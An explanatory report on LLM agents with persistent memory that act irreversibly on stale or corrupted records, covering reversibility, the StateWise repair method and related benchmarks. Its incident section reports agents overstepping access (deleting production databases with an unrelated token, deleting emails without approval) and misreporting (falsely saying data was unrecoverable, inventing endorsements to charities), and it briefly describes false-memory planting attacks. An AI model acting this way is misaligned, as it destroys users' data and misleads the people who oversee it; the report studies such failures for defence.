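# Irreversible actions taken by LLM agents on stale, conflicting or corrupted memory

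## Agents, stored beliefs and actions that cannot be undone

An LLM agent is software in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind a chatbot, works through a task in steps and uses tools. The tools are ordinary program functions that do things like look up an order, write a file, send an email or issue a refund. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, reserve the word "agent" for systems whose steps have observable effects of this kind, which excludes chatbots that only answer. Many agents also keep notes from one job to the next. If an agent acts on a wrong note, it can refund a customer who had no claim to the money or send a message that can't be unsent. Most research on how wrong notes lead to such actions, and on how to prevent them, dates from 2026, and much of it relies on simulated tools.

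Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a tool call as a contract between a model and an application. The developer lists the available operations and their inputs. The model outputs a structured request, such as the name of a refund function with an order number and an amount. The application's code, rather than the model, runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation, where the model can use it to pick the next step. A simple refund function pays out on whatever order number and amount it receives, whether the model took them from a lookup ten seconds ago or from a note four months old. But because the request and its execution are separate, other code can stop the call before it runs.

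By default, a model carries nothing over from earlier sessions. It works from its context window, the limited stretch of text it can read at once, and that text disappears when the session ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, calls an agent that starts afresh each time "episodic". It says the safety of such an agent is easy to reason about, because there is little to check beyond whether the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. Those checks are not enough for an agent with persistent memory, which is a store of records that the agent writes and later reads back, and that survives the end of the session. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the store is a directory of files that the model can create, read, update and delete. Other systems use databases or networks of linked notes. MemGPT, an early design from 2023,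 moved text between a small working area in the context window and a larger store outside it, an approach borrowed from operating systems. In all of these systems, the agent remembers a fact by rereading it as text.

### One fact, from lookup to payment

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for deciding when a stored belief is fit to act on, and gives a small customer-support example. An agent concludes from a lookup tool's result that order 841 is eligible for a refund, and later makes a refund call that depends on that belief. The call could plausibly come long after the lookup, with other steps in between.

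A customer complains about order 841. The agent calls the lookup tool and gets back an observation, which is a page of order data with dates, items, prices and an eligibility flag. The model then extracts what seems worth keeping and records it as a claim. In Li and colleagues' design, the record has an entity (order 841), an attribute (refund eligibility) and a value (eligible). It also includes the source and its authority, the permissions on the record, the period for which the claim holds, the writer's confidence, and links to any earlier records behind it. According to Ding and colleagues, most memory systems explicitly represent only the value.

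Overnight, a background job condenses the customer's records into a profile that includes the line "refund due on 841" but omits the date of the lookup. A week later, a different agent picks up the case in a new session and searches the store, which returns the profile line as the best match. The model puts 841 into a refund request and the application pays it, although nobody has looked at the order since the first session.

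Ding and colleagues divide this path into six stages: observe, write, validate, organise, retrieve and act. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides it more coarsely into formation, evolution and retrieval. The story of order 841 has no validation stage, so nothing checks the record before others can use it. Much of the literature leaves out this stage too. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieval and 87 with validation.

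*MemTrace* (2026) sorts memory system failures by the stage at which they occur: extraction never captured the right information, an update degraded it, a deletion removed it, retrieval missed it, or the model had it all in view and still answered wrongly. For an agent that issues refunds, a wrong fact is often more dangerous than a missing one, because the agent may look up the order again if a fact is missing but has no reason to do so if a wrong fact looks valid.

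Extraction can produce such a fact even when no source was wrong. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports an audit of the long-term stores of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, after a replay of past conversations. Of the proposals that the agents stored but the user had never acknowledged, 86–100% were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user. In the same way, a remark that order 841 might qualify for a refund could become a record that it does.

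### Wrong by the time of payment

Suppose the lookup was correct at the time, but the return period has since closed, or the customer has received the money through another channel. The record still reads "eligible". It is now stale, meaning that it was right when written but no longer matches the facts. *StateWise* (2026) notes that even an authentic record can become outdated as its environment changes. Checking the record's source would not expose the problem, because the source was fine.

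Another write may also have replaced the right value. For example, a supervisor corrects the record to "not eligible", and then a slower process that read the order data before the correction writes "eligible". Many memory systems settle competing writes by keeping the latest one, according to Li and colleagues, and under that rule the correction is lost. *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a March 2026 IT Brew article on rollback, describes a consultant's similar concern. CJ Combs had helped a cleaning-service client deploy an agent that decides whether an uploaded job-completion form should update an existing record or become a new one. A wrong decision could overwrite a good record and leave an inaccurate timeline, which could affect payouts. Combs added a second agent that holds new records in a buffer so that an employee can undo the mistake.

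The value can also be wrong from the start, because the lookup tool returned a wrong result and the agent copied it. When somebody later fixes the order data, and perhaps the record too, the customer's profile still contains "refund due on 841", because the job that wrote the profile ran before the fix. Li and colleagues describe this case, in which a polluted tool result survives in a summary and is still used to justify a wrong refund after the source has been corrected.

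The refund request can look identical in all of these cases, down to the order number and the amount. It would also look identical if the model had ignored the record and erred for some other reason. Attributing the error to the record therefore requires changing only the record and checking whether the proposed action changes.

### Why a stored error lasts

An agent without memory can also misread a lookup, but the mistake affects only one job, and the evidence is still in the conversation. A wrong record in memory can affect every later job involving the same customer, and new records can build on it. When a payment finally goes wrong, the faulty lookup may have happened weeks earlier, in another agent's session. Ding and colleagues note that filtering the current prompt doesn't fix this, because the error is already in the memory store. Li and colleagues argue that the harm occurs when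 a bad memory reaches an irreversible tool call, "converting a recoverable data error into an unrecoverable action".

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, measured how well planted errors survive. Their test system answers questions about long, multi-session conversations that contain images. In 133 cases, they took a question the system had answered correctly and put a plausible wrong value into the records behind the answer. They then replayed the conversation through every later merge and asked the question again. Each case also had a control run that only reordered the sentences of the same records, so that ordinary randomness in the model's output would not count as damage.

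By the end of the conversation, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory. The system answered wrongly in 45% of cases, against 2% in the control runs, and in 97% of those wrong answers it quoted the corrupted record as evidence. The failure rate rose by 68 percentage points over the control when no other record or image supported the right answer, but by only 10 when one did. When the same model was asked to look for faults in its own memory, with no hint that an answer was wrong, it found none in two thirds of cases.

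The experiment tested question answering and involved no payments. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the results don't show how often such errors arise in practice. One Qwen model also served as memory system, editor and judge. Still, the 97% matters for anyone who hopes to catch bad refunds by asking the agent to cite its evidence, because the agent will usually have some to cite.

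### What can be taken back

Zhai and colleagues distinguish what an agent believes, which is only text and can in principle always be restored to an earlier version, from what it has done to the world, which can be only partly reversed. How much can be reversed depends on the action.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime that holds back some outside effects until a task is ready to be finalised. The paper uses a holiday booking to illustrate how far different effects can be undone. An agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and sends a confirmation email, but then the trip falls through. The flight hold is reversible because it is refundable and the agent can release it without lasting effect. The hotel booking is compensable because the agent can cancel it, but the traveller is charged a fee. The email is irreversible because it has arrived and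 somebody may have read it.

Zhai and colleagues define the same classes formally. An action *a* is reversible if doing *a* and then some inverse action *a*⁻¹ leaves the world exactly as it was. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but a further action can bring the world to an acceptable state, usually at a cost. It is irreversible if no such action exists or the cost is prohibitive. They add a class for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file.

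Researchers who apply these definitions disagree about how to class a sent email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats an erroneous notification the same way. Mohammadi and colleagues class it as irreversible. So do Waghmare and Sufi (2026) in *Can You Undo It?*, for whom intended delivery of content to an outsider stays irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored message. The stricter reading seems the better default, because the same tool can send an email that a correction repairs, such as one with the wrong pick-up time, and one that a correction can't repair, such as one that gives a customer's address to a stranger.

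Waghmare and Sufi also give three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent (or whoever it acts for) must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the change. A refund that has reached the customer's account meets only the first condition. The company's books show what the balance was, but the company cannot take the money back out on its own, and the customer may have spent it.

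A reversible action can also become irreversible later. For example, it may be possible to cancel a refund while it is pending, but not after it settles. Li and colleagues give each tool a fixed label, reversible or irreversible, and concede that their model does not cover a refund that settles. Even a plain file edit can become irreversible in this way. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy undid an agent's edit perfectly if nobody had changed the file since, but erased the later work in all eight cases where someone had.

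In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin and told him it could not be restored. According to IT Brew, this was false, and saved checkpoints restored the data. This kind of recovery depends on owning the affected system. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells a rewind function for agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

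Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible. These labels are draft judgements about the tools and don't measure what agents do with them. They may also be too lenient. When one of the two reviewed 148 of the labels with AI help, 67 moved to a more severe class and six to a milder one.

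### Transactions, snapshots and commits

Databases have dealt with half-finished and competing writes for decades, and much of the work on agent memory borrows their vocabulary.

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that takes effect as a unit or not at all. The standard example is a transfer between two accounts, where a crash must never leave the money subtracted from one but not added to the other. For order 841, a transaction might mark the order as refunded and close the complaint.

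A snapshot is the state of the store when a transaction opens. If an agent opens a transaction at 10:00 and reads "eligible", it will keep reading "eligible" until the transaction ends, even if a supervisor changes the record at 10:01. This gives the agent consistent data, but the data may be out of date by the time the agent finishes, so the snapshot has to be compared with the current store before the agent's changes are committed.

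The commit is the step that turns a staged write into a belief that others may rely on. Until then the write is a draft, which the writer can discard before any other agent sees it. Li and colleagues use the word in this sense, for records in memory. Mohammadi and colleagues use it for the final settlement of outside effects, such as the moment a confirmation email is sent. Either kind of commit can happen without the other. An agent can commit the belief that order 841 is eligible and never pay, or, if nothing prevents it, pay on the basis of a draft.

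A database can abandon a transaction because everything the transaction touched is inside the database, but a refund issued by an agent takes effect outside the agent's system. Rollback is rare even for the parts the system can reach. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of their 435 works. Those 27 include systems that restore a stored fact, systems that compensate for a half-finished task and systems that try to undo an effect in the outside world, and the last group is the smallest.

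## When a stored record is the cause of a wrong action

When an agent with a wrong record in its memory issues a wrong refund, the error may have had some other cause. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues define when a wrong action can be attributed to the record. Their procedure, also named StateWise, looks for bad records and repairs them before the agent acts. They work with coding agents, which change software projects rather than make payments, but the definition does not depend on the type of action.

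### Three conditions

In their main example, an agent's memory contains an outdated record that a branch, a separate line of work in a shared software project, is unprotected. The project now forbids anyone to overwrite that branch's history. The agent reads the record and proposes a force push, a command that replaces the shared history with the agent's own version. If the record had been correct, the agent would have opened a pull request, which asks other people to review a change before it goes in.

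Peng and colleagues blame the record for a failure only if three things are true:

- The record is defective. Either its value doesn't match the current facts, or the record doesn't apply to the task at hand.
- The agent proposes a different action from the one it would have proposed with the correct record, when everything else it can see stays the same.
- The outcome is wrong or unsafe, meaning that it fails the task or breaks a fixed safety rule.

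In symbols, let *P* be the planner, the model that turns a task *T* and a set of retrieved records *S* into a proposed action. Write *r̂* for the record as stored and *r\** for its correct counterpart. The definition compares two actions:

*â* = *P*(*T*, *S*[*r̂*]) and *a\** = *P*(*T*, *S*[*r\**])

The record caused the failure if *r̂* is defective, *â* ≠ *a\**, and *â* leads to a bad outcome, regardless of how the record came to be wrong.

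The definition doesn't require *a\** to be a good action. An agent might refund the wrong customer when its record is wrong, but refund the wrong amount when the record is correct. The wrong record still counts as the cause under the definition, although correcting it would only have led to a different failure. This matters in practice because the agent in the main StateWise experiment failed about one task in five even when its memory was correct.

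### Finding the records that matter

A system that is about to act can't compare *â* with *a\**, because it doesn't know the correct value. It can more easily check whether the action depends on a given record. Peng and colleagues call a record decision-critical if changing or removing it changes the proposed action while all else stays fixed. To test this, the system runs the planner again with one record changed or removed and compares the two proposals.

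A decision-critical record can be correct. When a customer is owed a refund, for example, the record of their eligibility should be decision-critical. Retrieval is also a poor guide to which records are decision-critical, because a search of the memory store for order 841 may return twenty records when the refund depends on only one.

To ignore irrelevant differences, StateWise compares only each proposal's tool, operation, target, arguments and scope, so a different order number counts as a change but a reworded message to the user doesn't. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a single changed proposal might be due to chance. The only way to find out is to rerun the planner several times with and without the alteration.

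*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) found that a robot's immediate movement could change when its memory changed, but that this did not show the memory was guiding the task. The researchers therefore gave robots a memory of the opposite task history, and the robots headed for the target that memory implied, even though it was the wrong one. Replacing the memory was not in itself what redirected them, because 95 of 96 control runs still succeeded when the replacement was rebuilt from the robot's own history. The same reasoning applies to an agent that issues refunds. If changing a stored record from "eligible" to "not eligible" makes the agent drop the refund, that is better evidence that the record guided the decision than if the agent does something different but unrelated.

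### Where the definition gets difficult

Suppose the agent's memory gives the delivery date of order 841 as 3 May when it was 5 May, and the return period is open either way. The agent proposes the same refund with either date, so the error doesn't seem to have caused this refund. But a week later, when the return period is about to close, the two dates could lead to different decisions. A procedure that checks only decision-critical records will leave the error in place until it could change a decision.

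Duplicate errors are a bigger problem. For example, the original record for order 841 might wrongly read "eligible" while the customer's profile wrongly reads "refund due on 841". If the removal test leaves out only one record, the planner still sees the other and proposes the refund. Neither record then counts as decision-critical, although together they are the whole reason for the refund.

When a record has a duplicate, changing one copy to the opposite value can work better than removing it, because the agent then sees two contradictory records and may stop to check. It may also just follow the unchanged copy. StateWise keeps conflicting records together for checking. For consequential actions, it also keeps records strongly linked to the action when the replanning test was inconclusive. These measures might catch some duplicates, but the experiments don't show how often, because each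 case had only one defective record.

The obvious fix is to remove records in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty candidate records need 20 tests to cover each record alone, 190 to cover every pair, and more than a million to cover every possible group. *Visual Inception* (2026) studies attacks that plant false memories in recommendation agents, and its defence reruns the agent without each retrieved memory in turn. Planting several memories with the same goal made the attacks more successful, but the paper leaves removing several memories at once to future work because of the number of combinations. Records copied from the same source could be altered as a group if the system has kept track of where each record came from.

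A correct record can also cause harm when an agent applies it in the wrong context. For example, permission to force-push to a developer's private branch does not extend to a shared one. Peng and colleagues count such a record as defective for the task, even though it is true. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) gives a small example from arithmetic. An agent's memory linked the word "Tuesday" in a problem to doubling a total. A new version of the problem kept the word but explicitly cancelled the doubling. The agent recognised that the correct answer was 61 but still answered 122.

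The "correct counterpart" of an out-of-scope record is less clear. If the store also contains a record that applies, such as the policy for the shared branch, the comparison is easy. If it doesn't, it makes sense to compare against the case where the out-of-scope record is absent, since the agent should not have used it.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). Some customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms could no longer find their bookings.

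According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as reported in Information Age, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided on its own to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds. Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* adds that the agent used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.

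This case doesn't fit the definition, because nothing in these accounts points to a record in the agent's memory with a false claim about the volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying". It said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. The stored token was involved, but it only gave access, and it worked. There is therefore no record to correct, so we can't compare the deletion with what the agent would have done after a correction.

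The agent's explanation is weak evidence because a model writes such explanations afterwards, when asked, and they may not match what produced the action. Crane and Railway are both interested parties, but their accounts agree on the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine with access to the whole account. The agent called an older API that deleted volumes immediately, while deletions made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to the API.

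A token with narrower permissions or a delayed deletion would have helped PocketOS, regardless of what the agent believed or where that belief came from. Repairing the agent's memory would not have helped, because no record is known to have been wrong.

### The search for a real incident

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to document a deployed agent that took an irreversible action because of a stale record in its own persistent memory, though several incidents come close.

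In February 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted the live systems of an online course platform, as the platform's owner, Alexey Grigorev, describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using the agent with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform began to create duplicates of systems that already existed. He told the agent to delete the duplicates and copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the live systems. It then ran Terraform's destroy command, which deleted two and a half years of student work and the automatic backups. The cloud provider needed about 24 hours to restore the data.

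The old file accurately described the live systems, but it was the wrong file because the job should have touched only the duplicates. The agent would have typed the same command with either file, so only comparing what it would delete in each case could show that the file mattered. The case resembles a late write, in which an old value replaces the current one just before an irreversible action, although the file belonged to Terraform and was not part of the agent's memory.

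Amazon states that, in an outage in early 2026, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A person rather than an agent took the action, and the source was a shared document rather than an agent's memory. Amazon published the statement to rebut press coverage that blamed AI for several outages. Fortune (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that an internal document written for a meeting originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

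In another February case, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent tried to delete her emails although she had told it to ask for approval first. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent lost the instruction when the system condensed its context to save space.

The closest example involving memory comes from the AI Village, a public project in which agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals with their own computers, email accounts and memory files. Some Claude agents built a benefits eligibility checker and offered it to charities, including Heifer International, which declined. One agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this was "social proof". Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, reports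 that the supposed validation was saved to memory as an essential part of all future outreach. The claim grew from email to email, until agents were telling charities that Heifer was using the tool on a huge scale.

These were real emails to real organisations, based on a false note in persistent memory. The note was wrong from the start rather than stale, and it is doubtful that it caused the false claims. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, found that the memory of another agent, Claude Opus 4.1, contained both the "social proof" claim and the fact that Heifer had said no. The same agents later promoted a puzzle game without any such note, and most of them were inventing claims within five to ten emails. They might well have exaggerated without the note in the earlier case too, in which case the definition's second condition is not met. Most of the roughly 300 emails went to addresses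 that the agents had made up, so only a few dozen reached anyone.

The lack of a confirmed case doesn't show that such incidents are rare. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reports of agent incidents and found that reports usually describe the outcome but rarely the mechanism. They also corrected details in 76 of the reports after checking better sources. When a report named several causes, they recorded the one closest to the agent's decision. This rule could hide a stale record, because deleting the wrong database would count as "wrong target" even if an old note had supplied the target. Some errors may also go unnoticed for a long time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of failures in one working agent system, including fluent reports to a user about nonexistent crises. Thousands of automated tests prevented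 none of the new kinds of failure, and the best detector was a person reading the output.

Wang and colleagues also offer a way to test a suspected cause. They rebuild an incident offline in two versions, one with the hazard that the report blames and one without it, and run current models on both. The effect of the hazard is the difference in how often harm occurs:

*τ* = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

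The hazard in the Replit database deletion of July 2025 was a test suite that shared the live database. Current models wiped the data in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs with a separate one. An investigator with access to an agent's memory could test a stale record the same way, by running the agent with the stale record and, as a control, with the correct one. This compares *â* with *a\**, over enough runs to allow for chance.

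### Signs of the pattern in real coding sessions

Peng and colleagues looked for the problem in SWE-chat, a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents. They sampled 100 sessions and had a model search them for chains of four parts: an earlier fact, a later action that depended on it, evidence that the fact no longer held, and a visible consequence. The model found 60 chains, and 40 remained after a check of the quoted passages and the order of events. The consequences in these 40 were failed tasks, corrections by users or unsafe changes.

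Forty chains in 100 sessions is not a failure rate. One session can contain several chains, the sessions came mainly from one family of agents, and the audit relied on a model's annotations. The sample also consists of single sessions, so an outdated fact may have been in the conversation rather than in a store that outlasts it. Most importantly, nobody reran the sessions with the fact corrected, so the researchers are right to call them "candidate" chains.

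### One wrong record in 150 tasks

Peng and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 150 coding tasks that an agent could carry out in a test environment. In 125 of them the agent had to change something, and in the other 25 the right response was to stop. Each task had one target record in memory. The researchers ran the same agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, with that record correct, corrupted or removed, and kept the rest of the memory, the task and the workspace the same.

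| Target record | Correct and safe outcome, all tasks | Correct and safe outcome, tasks that need a change | Unsafe action, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |

Because only the target record differed, the drop from 80.7% to 38.7% is good evidence that a single wrong record can cause both failures and unsafe actions. The percentages imply that the agent handled at least 24 of the 25 "stop" tasks correctly in every condition, so nearly all the losses came from the 125 tasks that needed a change, and the overall figures understate the damage to those tasks. The experiment doesn't show how often a wrong record would matter in ordinary use, because the researchers chose target records that were relevant to the task.

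Removing the record prevented most of the unsafe actions but restored few of the correct ones. Without the record, the agent no longer had false information to act on, but it also lacked facts it needed. If a company deleted every doubtful note from its refund agent's memory, that would be safer than leaving wrong ones in place, but many customers would still not get the refunds they were owed.

### Repairing the record before acting

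StateWise intervenes when an agent proposes an action with outside effects. In the branch example, it stops the force push and first looks for the records that led to it, a stage Peng and colleagues call attribution. It collects records linked to the action's target, arguments, policy, environment or scope, then reruns the planner with each one removed or changed. The reruns use a temporary copy, so the stored records stay as they are. If removing or changing a record alters part of the proposed action, and the record is of the right type and scope for that part, StateWise marks the record for checking. Here it would mark the record that the branch is unprotected, but not a record about a branch with a similar name.

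Next, StateWise checks whether each marked record is still valid, using the record's source, age and scope and any conflicting evidence. If that doesn't settle the matter, it runs a read-only check for facts a program can observe, such as whether a branch is protected. If the question is what the developer wants, which a program can't observe, StateWise asks the developer, naming the disputed fact and where it applies. It then classifies the record as valid, defective or unresolved.

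If the record is defective, StateWise writes the correction to the persistent store. The new value replaces the old one only where the evidence applies. For example, proof that one branch is protected doesn't change the records for other branches. The store keeps the old value and the evidence against it as history.

The agent then plans again with the corrected record and, in this example, proposes a pull request. A final check compares the new proposal with the repaired records, the fixed safety rules and the agent's permissions. If the check fails or a marked record is still unresolved, the agent stops.

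For order 841, the read-only check would be a fresh lookup of the order, and the question might go to a supervisor who can approve exceptions. The lookup would catch a return period that had closed since the first session, but not an error in the order system itself, because StateWise would get the same wrong answer and treat it as confirmation. Trial runs and checks also take time and money, so when they are worth it is a separate question.

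### How well the repair worked

On the 150 tasks with the corrupted record, StateWise raised the share of correct and safe outcomes from 38.7% to 93.3%, with no unsafe actions. That result is still compatible with a true rate of unsafe actions of up to about 2%.

The 93.3% is also higher than the 80.7% that the plain agent reached with the correct record, so restoring the right value can't explain the whole gain. StateWise also gave the agent fresh evidence from the project, answers from a simulated developer and a second attempt at planning, and some of the gain probably came from these. An agent with correct memory might get part of the same benefit.

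Approval prompts, where a person must confirm each proposed action, did much worse on the same set. They prevented all unsafe actions, but only 36.0% of outcomes were correct, or 40.7% when the prompt also explained the agent's reasons. A person can veto a bad force push, but the veto gives the agent no alternative and leaves the wrong record in memory. The perfect safety score may also be optimistic, because the developers in the experiment were simulated. Peng and colleagues cite research showing that people who are repeatedly asked to confirm actions start to approve them routinely.

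Further comparisons used another set of 150 tasks with wrong records, this time with 105 that needed a change and 45 that called for a stop. StateWise reached 88.7% on this set, again with no unsafe actions. The score is lower than 93.3% because the tasks were different, not because StateWise got worse, so rival methods tested on this set should be compared with the 88.7%.

One of them, Live Refresh, tells the agent to inspect the current workspace and update its information, but lets it choose what to inspect and when. The agent did some refreshing in 105 of the 150 tasks. Across all 150, it got 42.0% right and acted unsafely in 15.3%. This suggests that a prompt instruction alone won't solve the problem, because an agent that trusts a record has no particular reason to check it. CRITIC, in which the agent uses feedback from tools to criticise and correct its own output, got slightly more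 tasks right (48.0%) but acted unsafely in 28.0%.

Safety Sentry judges the risk of each proposed action and then executes it, asks the user or refuses. It cut unsafe actions to 4.7%, but the agent completed only 3.9% of the tasks that needed a change. A low rate of unsafe actions can therefore mean little, since an agent that never acts would have a rate of zero.

Peng and colleagues also tested StateWise on the primary set with parts removed one at a time. Correct outcomes fell by 78.7 percentage points without the stage that determines whether records are valid, and by 76.7 points without persistent repair. In both versions the agent completed none of the tasks that needed a change, which fits the rule that StateWise must stop while a record is unresolved or uncorrected. Removing the link between evidence and a record's type and scope lowered correct outcomes by 27.3 points, so applying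 a correction to the right record matters a good deal.

The other results of this test are harder to interpret. Removing attribution lowered the agent's score by 53.3 points, to about 40%, which is roughly its score with no help. But it also disabled every later step, so the drop reflects the value of the whole procedure more than the value of finding the right record. Removing the replanning step lowered the score by only 2.7 points, which is surprising because replanning is supposed to carry the corrected record into the action. Removing the final check also lowered it by 2.7 points.

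The researchers tested whether corrections last by running 32 sequences of four related tasks, in which the first task could trigger a repair. Before each later task, they cleared the conversation and the workspace and kept only the persistent memory. With StateWise, the agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely, compared with 1.0% when the corrupted record stayed in place and 91.7% when the memory was correct from the beginning. The agent retrieved the repaired record in 97.9% of later tasks. It got every later task right in 29 of the 32 sequences, compared with 28 when the memory was correct from the beginning.

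Safety Sentry completed 2.1% of the later tasks, and Ask-or-Assume, which asks the user a question when the agent is uncertain, completed 6.2%. Neither method is designed to write verified corrections back to memory, so both were bound to score poorly. In practice, if a supervisor blocks the refund on order 841 and nobody corrects the record, the next agent to open the case will propose the same refund.

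The procedure also worked with other models. On a separate set of 20 tasks, it scored between 80.0% and 94.4% with four different planners, including Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, and produced no unsafe actions. It scored 93.4% on the 106 primary tasks with repositories, tools or other features that the researchers had not used in development. But each time, someone had to describe the tools, the records each action may depend on, and the read-only checks available. This is manageable for a code repository, which a program can inspect at will. Peng and colleagues note that outside services would need more such checks, and that groups of agents would need a way to settle who has the authority to correct what. Their tests leave out records that interact, corrections that contradict each other and evidence that is only partly available. They also used simulated developers, while real ones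 may be busy, mistaken or out of date.

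## Stale memories and why agents trust them

The StateWise tests began with records the researchers had already corrupted. In ordinary use, an agent first has to notice that a record has gone stale. Noticing is much easier when somebody states the change than when the agent has to infer it from other information.

### Explicit corrections

Suppose an agent has stored a customer's address in Leeds, and the customer writes, "I no longer live in Leeds, so please use my Bristol address." This is an explicit correction because the customer names the fact, rejects the old value and gives a new one. A memory system that finds the right record can overwrite it.

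Many systems instead keep both statements and search for the closest match when a question comes in. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with real facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. The store might contain one statement that he rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one that he rode for TotalEnergies. A question about his current team matches both about equally well because both contain his name. Across 468 facts, a standard similarity search returned an outdated statement first 53% of the time.

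Sorting the top results by date put the current statement first in 92.5% of cases, but the old one usually stayed in the list below it. The old statement can still affect the answer because a language model reads the whole list. Murshed compared two memory systems that returned the same top statement for every question and differed only in the results below it. When the statements had no dates, this difference changed one model's accuracy by 65.6 percentage points and another's by 29.5.

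Overwriting avoids the problem, but only if the system recognises that two statements concern the same fact. One common method overwrites the stored statement most similar to the new one. It put the current value first for 85.9% of questions when every statement used full names, but for 51.3% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Updates must also arrive in the right order. Overwriting works well when both conditions hold. In a test of simple updates in *TEPA* (2026), keeping only the latest value gave 89.0% correct answers, compared with 58.3% for keeping every value.

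### Implicit conflicts

A user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, they mention that they broke a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan a bike commute. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict. A conflict is implicit when the new message, combined with common knowledge, makes the old belief false, but no message since the old one states that it is false.

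They distinguish two types of conflict. In a co-referential conflict, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one attribute invalidates another, such as when the broken leg rules out the bike commute.

A propagated conflict could easily affect order 841. Suppose the order was for a jacket, and the agent has recorded it as eligible for a refund. The customer later asks how to wash the jacket and mentions having had the sleeves shortened. If the shop doesn't take back altered clothes, the record is now wrong, although the customer said nothing about a refund. A later search for "refund 841" might not return the message about the sleeves.

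STALE is a benchmark of 400 such scenarios, half of each type. Language models generated them and people reviewed them. Each scenario places the old and new messages among 50 chat sessions, with a total length of about 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Three questions per scenario make 1,200 in total. In the cycling example, they would test the following:

- Noticing the change: does the user still cycle to work?
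- Resisting a false premise: since the user cycles every day, can the assistant write a bike maintenance plan?
- Acting on the new fact: can the assistant suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table gives some of the results, with scores for co-referential conflicts first and propagated conflicts second. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from the project's code repository, icedreamc's *STALE and CUP-Mem*.

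| System | Noticing | Resisting | Acting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% / 21% | 10% / 9% | 42.5% / 36.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the best result for a model without a special memory system. It did worst on questions that assumed the old fact was still true. Refund requests often make this kind of assumption. If a customer relies on an outdated record and writes "since my order is eligible, please send the money", most of these models would accept the claim.

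### Why noticing a change is not enough

Chao and colleagues emphasise that a model can recognise a change and still fail to act on it. Qwen3.5-27B noticed 76% of co-referential conflicts but acted correctly on only 39%. Part of this gap may come from the grading, which was done by a language model. Compared with human graders, it rejected about one in six of the answers they accepted as acting correctly, but none of those they accepted as noticing the change. However, on propagated conflicts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 acted correctly more often than they noticed the change, perhaps because a general answer can happen to suit the new facts.

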